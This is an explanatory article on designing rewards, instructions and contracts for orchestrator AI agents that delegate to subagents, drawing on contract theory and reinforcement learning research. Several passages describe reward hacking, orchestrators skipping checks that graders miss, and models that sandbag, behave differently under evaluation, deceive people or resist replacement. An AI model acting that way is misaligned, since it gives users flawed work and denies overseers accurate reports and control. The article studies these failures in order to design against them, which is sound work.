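# Incentive design for orchestrator AI systems that delegate work to subagents

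## What an orchestrator does and where its incentives come from

An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the state of the task, uses a tool such as a web search or a code editor, reads the result and chooses its next action. Each subagent usually works in its own context, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time, and reports back when it finishes. Product manuals also call the orchestrator the lead, main or root agent.

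Developers split work this way because one agent's context fills up and because several agents can search at once. On an internal research test at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a team in which Claude Opus 4 led subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent, according to *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). Teams also cost more, and Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) put the cost at 1.8 to 5.1 times that of one agent in a test on building web applications. A designer therefore wants an orchestrator that delegates when it helps and does it well. Incentive design means arranging training, instructions and payment with the aim that the orchestrator gains most by delegating well.

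### How current products arrange lead agents and subagents

OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a developer guide for the GPT-5.6 models, lists six actions for the lead agent: create a subagent, send it a message, give it a follow-up task, wait for an update, interrupt it, and list all agents with their status. Up to three subagents can work at once by default, and subagents can create their own subagents to any depth. A newer OpenAI interface, documented with the model GPT-6 Astra, raises the default limit to six.

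Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes several arrangements on the company's hosted platform. A lead agent can delegate to subagents one level deep, with at most 25 open at a time, read their reports and send them further questions. It can instead write a "dynamic workflow", a program that runs many agents in phases and combines their results in the background. Or it can do the work itself and consult an advisor, a model at least as capable as the lead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also has subagents, along with an experimental feature called agent teams, in which the agents share a task list, claim items from it and message one another directly. Most of these products keep a clear hierarchy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) supports that choice, reporting that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools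 with defined inputs and outputs, and struggle when they have to deal with each other as peers.

The arrangements differ in how much the lead sees. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a Claude Code subagent keeps its search results and logs in its own context and returns only a summary. In a dynamic workflow, the program passes results from one agent to the next without going through the lead, so any check on those results generally has to be written into the program before the run starts.

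### One delegated job, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a report with citations on the semiconductor shortage, and the orchestrator delegates it to five subagents. The orchestrator's effort consists of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), tool calls and time. A budget, a time limit or a habit from training can make it put in less effort, even though a model does not get tired. Only some of these savings are visible in the finished report.

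The orchestrator first has to decide whether to delegate at all. OpenAI recommends a team when the work splits into independent, bounded parts, and a single agent when each step depends on the one before. The report suits a team, but a question about the year the shortage began does not. Early versions of Anthropic's system launched 50 subagents for simple queries. To fix this, Anthropic added scaling rules to the prompt: one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a direct comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Over-delegation still happens, and Anthropic's November 2026 guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, has a section on sessions that start more subagents than the task needs. Under-delegation is harder to spot, because over-delegation raises the bill, while one agent that skims five topics can turn in a report as long as a team's.

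The orchestrator then divides the work among subagents. It might assign them the 2021 car-chip shortage, current supply chains, planned factories, government subsidies and demand forecasts. If it overlooks export controls, nothing in the report will show that the topic is missing.

Each subagent then needs a brief, and Anthropic found that a usable one contains an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The company at first let its lead agent write one-line instructions, and when the topic was the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. A good brief takes more thought than a one-line instruction, but the user ordinarily sees neither. Sometimes the developer can't see them either. According to The Decoder's July news report *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts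 instructions between AI agents*, Codex has since early June 2026 encrypted the instructions its main agent passes to subagents. At the time of the report, encryption was compulsory for the two larger GPT-5.6 models, developers who opened the session history found an unreadable string in place of the task description, and OpenAI had not explained why it made the change.

The orchestrator separately decides who does the work. Claude Code's lead picks a subagent by matching the task to the subagent's written description, and a developer can route some subagents to cheaper models. A cheaper model may be fine for listing subsidies but poor at weighing two conflicting demand forecasts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes four options, which are doing the task oneself, handing it to a subagent whose abilities are fully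 known, handing it to an outside agent that has earned trust, and trying an agent one has never worked with. A reader of the finished report can't tell which of these the orchestrator chose.

While the subagents work, the orchestrator may watch them or just wait. In Anthropic's 2025 system, it had to wait for each batch to finish and could not steer the subagents. Newer products let it send them messages and interrupt them. The records of this supervision need careful reading, though. OpenAI warns developers that a completed "wait" action does not mean the subagent has finished its task. A log can also contain an approval that no agent or person considered. In Claude Code's agent teams, a teammate in planning mode sends the lead a plan for approval, and Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* says that the software approves it on arrival without the lead reviewing it.

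When the five reports come back, the orchestrator can check them or accept them as they are. Verification means checking a subagent's result against something other than its own report, so rereading the report for tone and consistency doesn't count. According to Anthropic's *Outcomes* (a worked example for developers), the trouble with cited research is that agents are good at producing things that look done. One topic gets thin coverage, a quotation no longer matches its source, or a citation rests on a press release when the original filing was available. To catch the misquotation, the orchestrator has to read the source, which is the work it delegated to avoid. Verification is probably the step where it can save the most effort and leave the least evidence of having done so. Tomašev and colleagues treat ease of checking as a property of the task, which they call verifiability. Mathematical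 proofs and formally verified code are easy to check, so it hardly matters who produced them, whereas open-ended research needs either trusted workers or expensive, labour-intensive oversight.

The orchestrator can save effort in a similar way, though less of it, when it combines results. If two subagents return different figures for factory capacity, it can investigate the discrepancy or report one figure without mentioning the other. Anthropic's system passes the findings to a separate citation agent that locates the passage supporting each claim. This helps with attribution, but a passage can support a claim and still come from a poor source.

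Last, the orchestrator has to decide when to stop. Anthropic saw early agents keep searching when they already had enough results. Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes makes the opposite mistake on long tasks, more often at its lower effort settings, and ends its turn with a list of what remains. The list makes that kind of early stop easy to see. Unfinished work is harder to notice when an orchestrator smooths three thin sections into fluent prose, because it doesn't list what is missing.

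### Three ways an incentive reaches the orchestrator

The deepest influence on an orchestrator's incentives is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring what it does. The model attempts many tasks, with some variation between attempts. A grader, which may be a test, a program, another model or a person, scores each attempt, and the score is the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. The model keeps the resulting habits when it is put into use, though it no longer receives rewards.

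An orchestrator can learn to delegate through the same process. Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, divides delegation into five decisions: when to launch a subagent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. None of the works Zhang collected up to May 2026 explicitly trained the decision to stop. It is unclear how many commercial orchestrators learned to delegate this way. The clearest public case is Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which described training its K2.5 model to run up to 100 subagents. Zhang found public accounts of how agents work together in Codex and Claude Code, but no disclosure of whether their makers train coordination itself.

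Rewards come in two basic kinds. An outcome reward depends only on how the finished task is graded. For example, the orchestrator gets 1 if the semiconductor report passes and 0 if it fails, regardless of how many subagents it used or what it checked. A process reward gives the orchestrator credit for a step along the way, such as a tenth of a point each time it opens a source that a subagent cited.

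Both kinds raise the problems of credit assignment and reward hacking. Credit assignment means working out how much each agent or decision contributed to a shared result. If the report fails because the section on subsidies cites a law that does not exist, the developer has to decide how much of the blame belongs to the subagent that invented the law, and how much to the orchestrator that wrote a vague brief and never looked the law up. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading. For example, if the grader counted footnotes, an orchestrator might pad every paragraph with irrelevant ones.

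Instructions are the second channel, and the one open to developers who cannot train the model. They set goals and limits, and can be very brief. Vals AI told its lead agents to split the work into independent parts, delegate each one, then integrate and verify the result. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which Anthropic told the lead of 999 helpers to split the problem and assign the parts. Instructions can also directly change how much a model delegates. OpenAI suggests one message that forbids subagents unless the user asks for them, and another that invites the model to use them whenever parallel work would materially improve speed or quality.

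The most useful instruction for quality is an acceptance rule, which states when a subagent's work counts as done. In Anthropic's sample for a team reviewing contracts, a second agent reviews every contract, including those where the first agent found nothing, and the team redoes and re-reviews whatever fails. For the semiconductor report, the equivalent rule would be that no section is finished until another agent has opened every source the section cites.

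An instruction works only to the extent that training has made the model inclined to follow it. For example, Anthropic offers developers a line telling the agent to describe its plan and wait for permission before starting a workflow, but notes that nothing enforces it. Other controls are enforced. A session budget pauses workflow runs once the session has used its allowance, and in agent teams, a developer's script can prevent a task from being marked complete. Anthropic's "outcomes" feature sends finished work to a separate grader that applies a written list of criteria in its own context, and by default the agent gets up to three rounds of revision, as The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* reported when the feature reached public beta. These controls can conflict, because under a fixed budget the orchestrator can't use the tokens it spends checking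 a source for another search.

Payment is the third channel, but it mostly lies in the future, because in the products described above the orchestrator and its subagents normally work for the same customer. It would matter if the orchestrator bought its section on demand forecasts from a market-research firm's agent. That agent would answer to the firm, and if the firm were paid on delivery, it would have reason to configure the agent for speed. Tomašev and colleagues expect the problem of divided loyalties to take a different form in such markets, where agents act for different people and organisations whose objectives the buyer doesn't know.

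### What a reward for results might do

In economics, a principal delegates work to an agent, which can be a person, a firm or a program. The orchestrator is the user's agent when the user requests the report, and it becomes a principal when it briefs five subagents. Moral hazard arises when the principal benefits from effort that is a burden to the agent but cannot observe that effort. For example, the user cannot see whether the orchestrator opened the filing behind a quotation, so the orchestrator can skip that step.

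It is unclear how well the comparison fits. A human contractor who cuts corners wants free time, and it isn't obvious that a language model wants anything similar. Tomašev and colleagues grant that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests or behaved differently when they detected an evaluation. Even without a hidden agenda, an orchestrator will tend to skip checks if its training or budget favors skipping them, and the user is then just as badly off as if it had meant harm.

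The textbook response to hidden effort is to pay for results, which the principal can see. For an orchestrator, that means an outcome reward. The central design question is whether this reward produces better delegation or just more delegation with less checking. There is a decent case that it improves delegation, since clear briefs and real checks make the report more likely to be right. But using more tokens can also raise scores. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that token usage explained 80% of the variation in performance, and launching more subagents is an easy way to use more tokens.

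Checking, by contrast, earns an outcome reward only if the grader would have caught the mistake. The probability of this, called the detection rate, can be low for research reports. Anthropic graded its research system with a language model that scored factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. But human testers were the ones who noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, sites built to rank high in search results, over academic papers and other authoritative sources. An orchestrator rewarded by a grader that missed this problem would have had little reason to ask its subagents for better sources.

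## How much of the reward should depend on results

An outcome reward gives an orchestrator little reason to avoid mistakes that the grader would miss. Economists have studied this problem, and a simpler one, in paying people and firms for results. In the simpler problem, the principal can measure the result accurately but cannot see the work behind it, and must decide how much of the result's value to give the agent. In the harder one, the principal can measure only part of what matters, and a bigger reward can make the work worse. It is unclear how far either analysis applies to a language model, which doesn't earn money.

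### Paying a share of quality

Suppose the orchestrator buys the semiconductor report's section on demand forecasts from a market-research firm, whose own AI agent writes it. The orchestrator can score the finished section but cannot see which model wrote it or how many tokens the model used. Sreenivas and Larson (2026) analyse this arrangement in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*. The buyer offers a linear contract, which pays the firm a fixed share *a* of the value of the work, and the firm then picks a model and a token budget. With a share of 0.3, a section worth 80 earns the firm 24 and leaves the buyer 56.

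Quality depends on the number of tokens *x* through the curve

q = M(1 − e^(−kx)).

M is the accuracy, in percent, that the model would approach with unlimited tokens, and *k* sets how fast it approaches that ceiling. Each extra token adds less than the one before. With k = 0.005, the first 200 tokens bring the model to 63% of its ceiling and the next 200 bring it to 86%.

Each token also costs the firm an amount *c*, on a scale where one point of quality is worth 1 to the buyer. The firm's profit is aq − cx, and it keeps adding tokens until the next one costs as much as the firm's share of the improvement, which happens when aMk·e^(−kx) = c. Even the first token is worth buying only if the share is above

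t = c/(Mk),

the activation threshold. Below it the firm does no work. Above it the firm spends (1/k)·ln(a/t) tokens, and putting that number back into the curve gives a quality of M(1 − t/a).

The buyer keeps (1 − a)·M(1 − t/a), where a is the firm's share and M is the model's quality ceiling. A larger share raises the quality the firm delivers but leaves the buyer a smaller fraction of it, and the best share for the buyer is the square root of t. For a model with t = 0.01, the best share is only 0.1, because the firm already delivers 90% of the model's ceiling at that share.

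The choice of model complicates this. A better model usually has a higher ceiling but also a higher activation threshold, so at low shares the firm earns more with the cheap one. As the share rises, the firm captures more of the difference in quality, until the better model becomes more profitable and the firm switches to it all at once. For example, a cheap model might have M = 70 and t = 0.01, and a better one M = 90 and t = 0.04.

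| Firm's share | Model the firm picks | Quality | Buyer keeps | Firm's profit | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | cheap | 63.0 | 56.7 | 4.7 | 61.4 |
| 0.20 | cheap | 66.5 | 53.2 | 11.2 | 64.4 |
| 0.45 | better | 82.0 | 45.1 | 28.2 | 73.3 |
| 1.00 | better | 86.4 | 0 | 74.8 | 74.8 |

The firm switches to the better model only when its share reaches about 0.45. The buyer then gets quality of about 82 but keeps only about 45. At a share of 0.1, the buyer gets the cheap model's quality of 63 and keeps about 57, so a buyer who cares about its own payoff will accept the cheap model. Raising the share to 0.2 mostly wastes money, since the firm keeps the increase and still uses the cheap model. If the buyer could see which model ran, it could offer 0.2 on condition that the firm used the better one, get quality of 72 and keep 57.6.

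The best share depends on how much quality is worth to the buyer. If each point of quality were worth twice as much, both activation thresholds would halve. The firm would switch to the better model at a share of about 0.22, and the buyer would do better paying for that model, keeping about 64 instead of about 60 with the cheap one.

The last column of the table shows how much value is lost because the buyer can't see the firm's choices. The best contract for the buyer creates 61.4 of value when 74.8 is available. In principle, the buyer could recover the difference by giving the firm the whole value of the work and charging it a fee in advance, but few subcontractors would pay for the right to write a section of somebody else's report. Paying the firm a fixed fee instead doesn't help, because the firm receives it whichever model it chooses and however many tokens it uses.

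This assumes that the buyer can observe quality for free. Sreenivas and Larson also work out the case in which every check costs the buyer a fixed amount. The best share stays the same, but the contract stops being worth offering once a check costs more than the buyer would keep, which is 56.7 for the cheap model here. The effect is mild, but this result assumes that the buyer checks every time and that the check is always right.

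### Testing the contract with small models

Sreenivas and Larson tested whether real models follow the curve by running six small open-weight models on 2,962 competition mathematics problems from MATH and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. For each token budget, they counted the questions each model answered correctly within that budget. The curve explained at least 98% of the variation for every model on both tests, once they allowed for a burn-in period in which a model uses tokens before it gets anything right. On MATH, the two DeepSeek reasoning models needed about 1,000 tokens before their accuracy rose above zero, and the smallest Llama model needed 134.

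A long burn-in can outweigh greater ability. On MATH, the smaller DeepSeek model has a ceiling of 75 and the smallest Llama has a ceiling of 50. But DeepSeek has a long burn-in and costs 50% more per token, so the firm would do better to choose Llama whatever share of the work's value it received, even all of it.

They then replaced the firm with a bandit algorithm, a program that tries the available options and gradually favours those that have earned the most. In each of 2,000 rounds it received a random share, chose one of two models and one of 21 token budgets, and earned its share of the accuracy on 16 questions minus the cost of the tokens. In all ten pairings where the theory predicted a switch between models at some share, the program learned to switch within 16% of that share. For the two Llama models on MATH, for example, the predicted share was 0.37 and the program switched at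 0.41. In the other four pairings the theory predicted no switch, and the program learned to stay with one model. A second program then played the buyer on MATH, choosing among 21 shares for 3,000 rounds, and settled close to the share that was best according to the theory.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Sreenivas and Larson set the stronger model's price in most pairings so that a switch would occur. Every question had a correct answer that a program could check, which is not true of a demand forecast. The bandit algorithm is designed only to increase its earnings, so it was almost certain to respond to the contract.

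An appendix tests a setup closer to the orchestrators people use, with three larger language models in place of the firm. Each received a prompt with the two models' prices, the instruction to maximise profit, and a log of its last 20 decisions. All three correctly chose the better model more often as the share rose, but they spent too few tokens, and two chose the expensive model too often at low shares.

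Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, report a similar weakness. In early experiments on economic reasoning, AI agents could predict what resources different tasks would need but did not necessarily use the predictions well. They describe a test by Hamri and Talgam-Cohen in which an agent had to split a fixed budget among the stages of a project. The agent either divided the money itself or only estimated how much quality each amount of spending would buy at each stage, leaving a conventional algorithm to divide the money. The second approach kept more of the quality that an unlimited budget would have bought, and its lead grew as budgets tightened and projects got harder. Ordinary software may therefore be better suited to setting token budgets, using the orchestrator's estimates.

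### Paying for tokens

AI services commonly charge by the token, and the linear contract shows the problem with this. If the firm earns a fixed price for each token, its profit is the margin per token times the number of tokens, regardless of quality. It earns the most by running the model with the largest margin, probably the cheap one, for as long as the buyer will tolerate. In the example above, the cheap model's quality approaches 70 but never exceeds it, however many tokens it uses, while the better model would have reached 82. Sreenivas and Larson expect an agent paid this way to be wordy, deliberate at length over simple problems and quietly use weaker models. Competition and reputation presumably limit all three behaviours, but the paper's model includes neither.

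*Is Your LLM Overcharging You? (2025)* points out that a provider can also bill for more tokens than its model produced, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. Its algorithm lets a provider overcharge significantly without raising suspicion, even when the provider has to be open about how the model generates text. Charging by the character removes this incentive but doesn't discourage wordiness, since longer answers still cost more.

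A flat subscription has the opposite problem, because the provider earns the same however little computation it spends on a request. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen say that early designs often become industry norms despite being suboptimal, and that this arguably happened with AI pricing. Paying for quality avoids both problems, but only if the buyer can measure quality. Otherwise, it is much less clear whether the buyer should pay a flat fee or pay for whatever it can measure.

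### When the grader measures only part of the work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have decent measures of output. They answered that most jobs consist of several tasks, and that strong incentives for the tasks an employer can measure draw effort away from the ones it can't. A factory that pays by the piece but has no good way to inspect the pieces gets more of them at lower quality. Critics of paying teachers by test scores similarly argued that it would draw effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. The paper also mentions a case that would count as reward hacking in an AI system. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, passed students the answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own performance rating.

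In their clearest result, a contractor remodels a home. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing. The contractor divides one stock of effort between the two tasks, will do a reasonable amount of work without any bonus, and doesn't mind how that work is split. Under these assumptions the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. Any bonus moves all the effort to speed, which makes the job worthless. Without one, the contractor divides the effort as the homeowner asks.

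For an orchestrator, the number of subtasks it finishes corresponds to finishing on time, and the reliability of the results corresponds to attention to detail. Suppose its budget covers ten unchecked sections or five checked ones, and that an unchecked section is right 80% of the time and a checked one 98% of the time. If the orchestrator is rewarded for each finished section, it gets twice the reward by skipping the checks. But if the user needs every section to be right, the unchecked report succeeds about 11% of the time and the checked one about 90%.

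An outcome reward would not have this problem if its grader caught wrong sections, because the reward would then measure reliability too. The multitask result is therefore an argument against combining strong outcome rewards with a low detection rate, not against outcome rewards in general.

The advice to pay nothing for results comes from the extreme assumption that the unmeasured task is essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a general rule, which is simple for an agent that is indifferent to risk:

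pay for the measured task = B₁ − B₂·(C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The fraction, which comes from the agent's costs, is the amount of unmeasured effort that each unit of measured effort displaces. If finishing more subtasks is worth 10, checking is worth 8, and each unit of effort on finishing displaces half a unit of checking, the reward for finishing should be 6. If checking also helped the orchestrator finish later subtasks, the fraction would be negative and the reward should rise above 10. Checking could plausibly help in this way on long coding jobs, where an early bug blocks everything that follows, but this is less plausible for a report whose sections stand alone.

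Fixed wages only work if the worker does some work without a bonus. For the cases in between, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest separating the tasks or restricting the agent's choices. An employer can give the measurable tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure ones to another, with weak incentives. It can also limit what workers may do, since rules can replace bonuses when performance is hard to measure. For an orchestrator, the first remedy suggests a separate checking agent whose reward does not depend on how many subtasks get finished, and an acceptance rule is an example of the second.

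*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied the multitask argument to AI. In its example, a designer who asks a robot to get coffee thinks of this as one task, but it is really two, because the robot must also avoid harming the people in the break room. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) formalised the argument. In its model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among many aspects of quality, only some of which are graded. A number between 0 and 1 represents how much the grader influences the agent's behaviour, and the user's real aims account for the rest. If that number is one half, and the user and the grader care equally about every aspect they consider, the agent gives graded aspects a weight of 1 and ungraded ones a weight of one half. The agent will therefore neglect the ungraded aspects at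 least somewhat whenever the grader has any influence.

Wang and Huang add that the gap widens as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools that interact adds another way to fail. If a fifth of the pairs interact, an agent with 10 tools has at least 19 aspects of quality to grade, and an agent with 20 has at least 58. Subagents are probably similar, since every hand-off between them can fail.

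Their further conclusion, that the distortion grows without bound as coverage falls towards zero, does not follow from their model. The distortion comes from grading some aspects heavily and others not at all. With no grading, every aspect loses the same fraction of its weight, so the agent divides its effort exactly as the user would want, like the contractor on a fixed wage.

### Whether a language model is an agent in the economic sense

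Both theories assume that someone responds to the reward. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that an orchestrator and its subagents meet the two conditions for a principal-agent problem, hidden information and conflicting goals. Hidden information is hard to dispute, because a subagent reads material that the orchestrator never sees, neither can interpret the other's internal computation, and an orchestrator that read everything its subagents read would have no reason to delegate. For conflicting goals, they rely on experiments in which models deceived people or resisted replacement. Much of that evidence comes from simulated scenarios that set up a conflict on purpose, so it shows that models can acquire such goals but not how often an orchestrator writing a report has them.

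People don't maximise utility as the theory assumes, but Rauba and colleagues argue that the assumption suits language models better because developers train them to optimise an objective. I think that is only half right, because a model can learn habits that serve the objective in training but not elsewhere. They also concede that a "contract" is ill-defined for a language model, and suggest treating the model's public release as the nearest thing to signing one.

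The most important objection is that nobody pays a trained model and it may want nothing for itself. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that most current agents have hidden agendas and worry instead about imperfect objectives and reward hacking. The objection hardly affects the multitask result, because Wang and Huang require only that an agent behave as if it were maximising a weighted sum of graded and ungraded quality. A developer can test this by checking whether the agent divides its tokens consistently as budgets and prices change, then estimate the grader's influence by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

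The dispute matters for the remedy. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that developers can program or train an AI agent's "utility", which no employer can do with staff. If they are right, a developer who finds an orchestrator skipping checks should fix its objective and has little need for clever contracts. Rauba and colleagues answer that custom training rewards have not stopped self-preservation goals from emerging, and they want penalties, audits and reputation systems as well. Each view could be right for different systems.

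### Where the theory holds

Contract theory applies best to payment, because the party that receives the money is a firm with costs and a profit to protect. Research papers differ on whom they mean by "the agent". *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment (2026)* contrasts earlier work, in which the agent is the company selling the model's services, with its own analysis, in which the agent is the model. When an orchestrator buys a forecast from another company, the agent is that company. The company will choose its models and token limits according to the contract, whether or not its model has goals of its own, so both the linear contract and the multitask warning apply.

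The case for incentives is weakest when they appear only in instructions. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts that offered five models tips of $1,000 or a trillion dollars, or threatened to punch them or report them to HR. The models answered hard science and engineering questions, each question 25 times under each condition. The offers and threats made no meaningful difference overall, although accuracy on some individual questions rose or fell by more than 30 percentage points. The models are old, and extra effort may not help much on multiple-choice questions.

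Stated payoffs have more effect when they define the task. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), which builds on Holmström's theory of teams, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra began paying for a check close to the share at which it becomes worthwhile according to the theory. Claude Fable 5 paid for the check in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lost it points. A payoff in a prompt seems to work as an instruction about priorities, which a model may weigh against others.

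Only some of these results apply to training. The multitask result does, since training strengthens whatever the grader rewards. The advice to offer a small share does not, because the share is small only to save the buyer money, and a training reward costs the developer nothing to give. A developer who owns both the orchestrator and its output is in the position of the last row of the table, where the reward is the full value of the result minus the true cost of the tokens. The switching effect also applies to training. If the reward penalizes token use too heavily relative to quality, an orchestrator can learn to send everything to the cheap model, and small increases in the weight on quality may change nothing until the weight is high enough for it to choose a different model.

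The remaining reason to hold back an outcome reward in training is that the grader misses part of the work. The equivalent of a fixed wage would be to leave that behaviour out of the reward and rely on the model's existing habits, which makes sense only if those habits are good.

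## Writing the training reward for an orchestrator

A developer who trains an orchestrator has to express good delegation as a reward formula, which nearly always starts with a reward for the outcome. The developer can then penalize spending and time, add auxiliary rewards that help the model learn to delegate, and choose when to remove them. An added term can help the model learn something it would learn slowly or not at all from the outcome alone, but it also gives the model another way to raise its reward without doing better work.

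Many recent orchestrators learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts one task several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, then makes attempts with positive results more likely and the rest less likely. If four attempts earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the best one gets +1.7 and the others get −0.6 each. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that task, even if all four failed badly.

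### Rewarding only the result

The best evidence that an outcome reward can be enough comes from Sakana AI. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to direct much larger ones such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The Conductor reads a problem and writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step it writes an instruction, names the worker model that should follow it, and lists the earlier results that the worker can see. The output of the last step is the answer.

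A plan that the software cannot parse earns 0, a plan that runs but gives a wrong answer earns 0.5, and a correct answer earns 1. Once every attempt in a group parses, only correctness distinguishes their rewards. The formula has no terms for planning, checking, the number of steps or the price of the workers.

After 200 rounds of training on 960 problems, the Conductor beat the best published or measured score of every worker on all seven tests, mostly by small margins. It scored 87.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 84.8% for the best worker, and 83.9% against 82.9% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. The gap was wider when Nielsen and colleagues ran all the systems in one controlled setup, where the Conductor averaged 61.9% across three tests it had not trained on and the best single worker averaged 52.3%.

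Early in training, the Conductor gave sensible instructions but made no real use of verification. By the end, it used planners, wrote more targeted instructions and had workers verify and refine earlier output. On LiveCodeBench, it often wrote several planning steps followed by implementation and verification, while on MMLU's easier multiple-choice questions it usually stopped after one or two steps. It averaged three steps, although using five would not have lowered its reward.

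An outcome reward can therefore lead an orchestrator to check work even if it doesn't reward checking directly. This probably happened here because programming problems come with tests that run the code and catch most bugs, so a verification step raises the expected reward. The grader of a research report may catch far fewer mistakes, so verification may raise the reward less.

The Conductor also had an easier task than most orchestrators. It can't answer problems itself, so it never had to learn to delegate. Its workers were strong enough that many early attempts succeeded, and Nielsen and colleagues say this spared it the difficulty small models usually have in finding a good strategy. It also wrote the whole plan at once, so the reward came soon after its decisions. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), by contrast, describes a setting in which each subagent may work for dozens of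 steps before reporting, and the final reward arrives only after several subagents have finished.

*MAS-Orchestra* (2026) uses an even simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, although in some settings correctness also covers the answers to subtasks. A reward this coarse depends heavily on luck, because subagents behave differently each time they run. *E³-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by running the rest of a task several times after a decision and scoring how strong the evidence is that the decision helps. One success in one run scores 0.83, while four successes in four runs score 0.996. A decision that never leads to success scores 0.5.

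### Charging for money and time

An orchestrator rewarded only for outcomes will send every step to the most expensive model if that makes success even slightly more likely. Subtracting the cost from the reward discourages this, but it can give a cheap failure as high a reward as an expensive success.

Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, avoid this with a rule that pays nothing for an unsolved task. Their orchestrator, an 8-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, chooses among search tools, code interpreters, specialised models and large general models. Its reward has a term for correctness, which GPT-5 judges, a term for the money spent, a term for the time taken, and terms for how often it used each tool. The training program rescales each term so that the worst attempt in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1, then multiplies each by a weight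 that represents the user's preferences. Here is how the rule works on three attempts, ignoring the tool terms and giving correctness a weight of 1 and money and time 0.5 each:

| Attempt | Cost | Time | Reward under a plain sum | Reward under ToolOrchestra's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, expensive | $1.00 | 60 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solved, cheap | $0.20 | 30 s | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Failed, cheapest | $0.10 | 10 s | 1.00 | 0 |

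Under the plain sum, giving up early earns the same reward as an expensive solution. The rule is also useful because, when every attempt in a group solves the task, only money, time and tool preferences separate them. The pressure to economise therefore comes mostly from tasks that the orchestrator can already do.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects, the trained orchestrator scored 37.1% against 35.1% for GPT-5 and was 2.5 times as cost-efficient. On two other tests it beat GPT-5 by a wide margin at about 30% of the cost. On one of them, τ²-Bench, it called GPT-5 in only about 40% of its steps and still did better than an agent that used GPT-5 for every step. When Su and colleagues prompted 2025 models to orchestrate without training them for it, GPT-5 sent a disproportionate share of the work to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and the small model Qwen3-8B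 relied heavily on GPT-5, both largely regardless of what the task needed.

If the judge accepts unchecked answers as readily as checked ones, checking only uses more resources, and training on this reward teaches the orchestrator to stop doing it.

For time, the best-known measure comes from Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* by the Kimi Team (2026), defines "critical steps" by adding up, for each stage of a job, the lead agent's own steps and the steps of the slowest subagent running in that stage:

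critical steps = Σ over stages (lead's steps + steps of the slowest subagent).

Suppose the lead takes 2 steps and launches three subagents that take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The job takes 2 + 30 = 32 critical steps, whereas one agent doing the same work in series would need 54. If the lead splits the 30-step part evenly between two subagents, the total falls to 17. If it instead adds a fourth subagent to the original three and that subagent spends 25 steps on useless work, the total stays at 32.

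Moonshot presents that last property as a safeguard, since pointless subagents bring little benefit. But they also add no critical steps, even though they raise the total number of steps from 54 to 79. Checking does add critical steps. A subagent that spends 8 steps checking the slowest result can't start until that result exists, so it raises the critical-step count to at least 40. An orchestrator under a tight limit on critical steps therefore has a reason to launch more searches and skip the last check.

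*COLLATOR* (2026) separately penalizes each agent in a plan, each dependency between agents and the depth of the longest chain. This discourages padding, but it also penalizes adding an agent at the end of a chain to check the work. *Parason* (2026), which trains a single model to reason in parallel branches, adds a capped bonus for shortening the longest branch and gives every wrong answer a negative base score, so that correctness stays the main signal.

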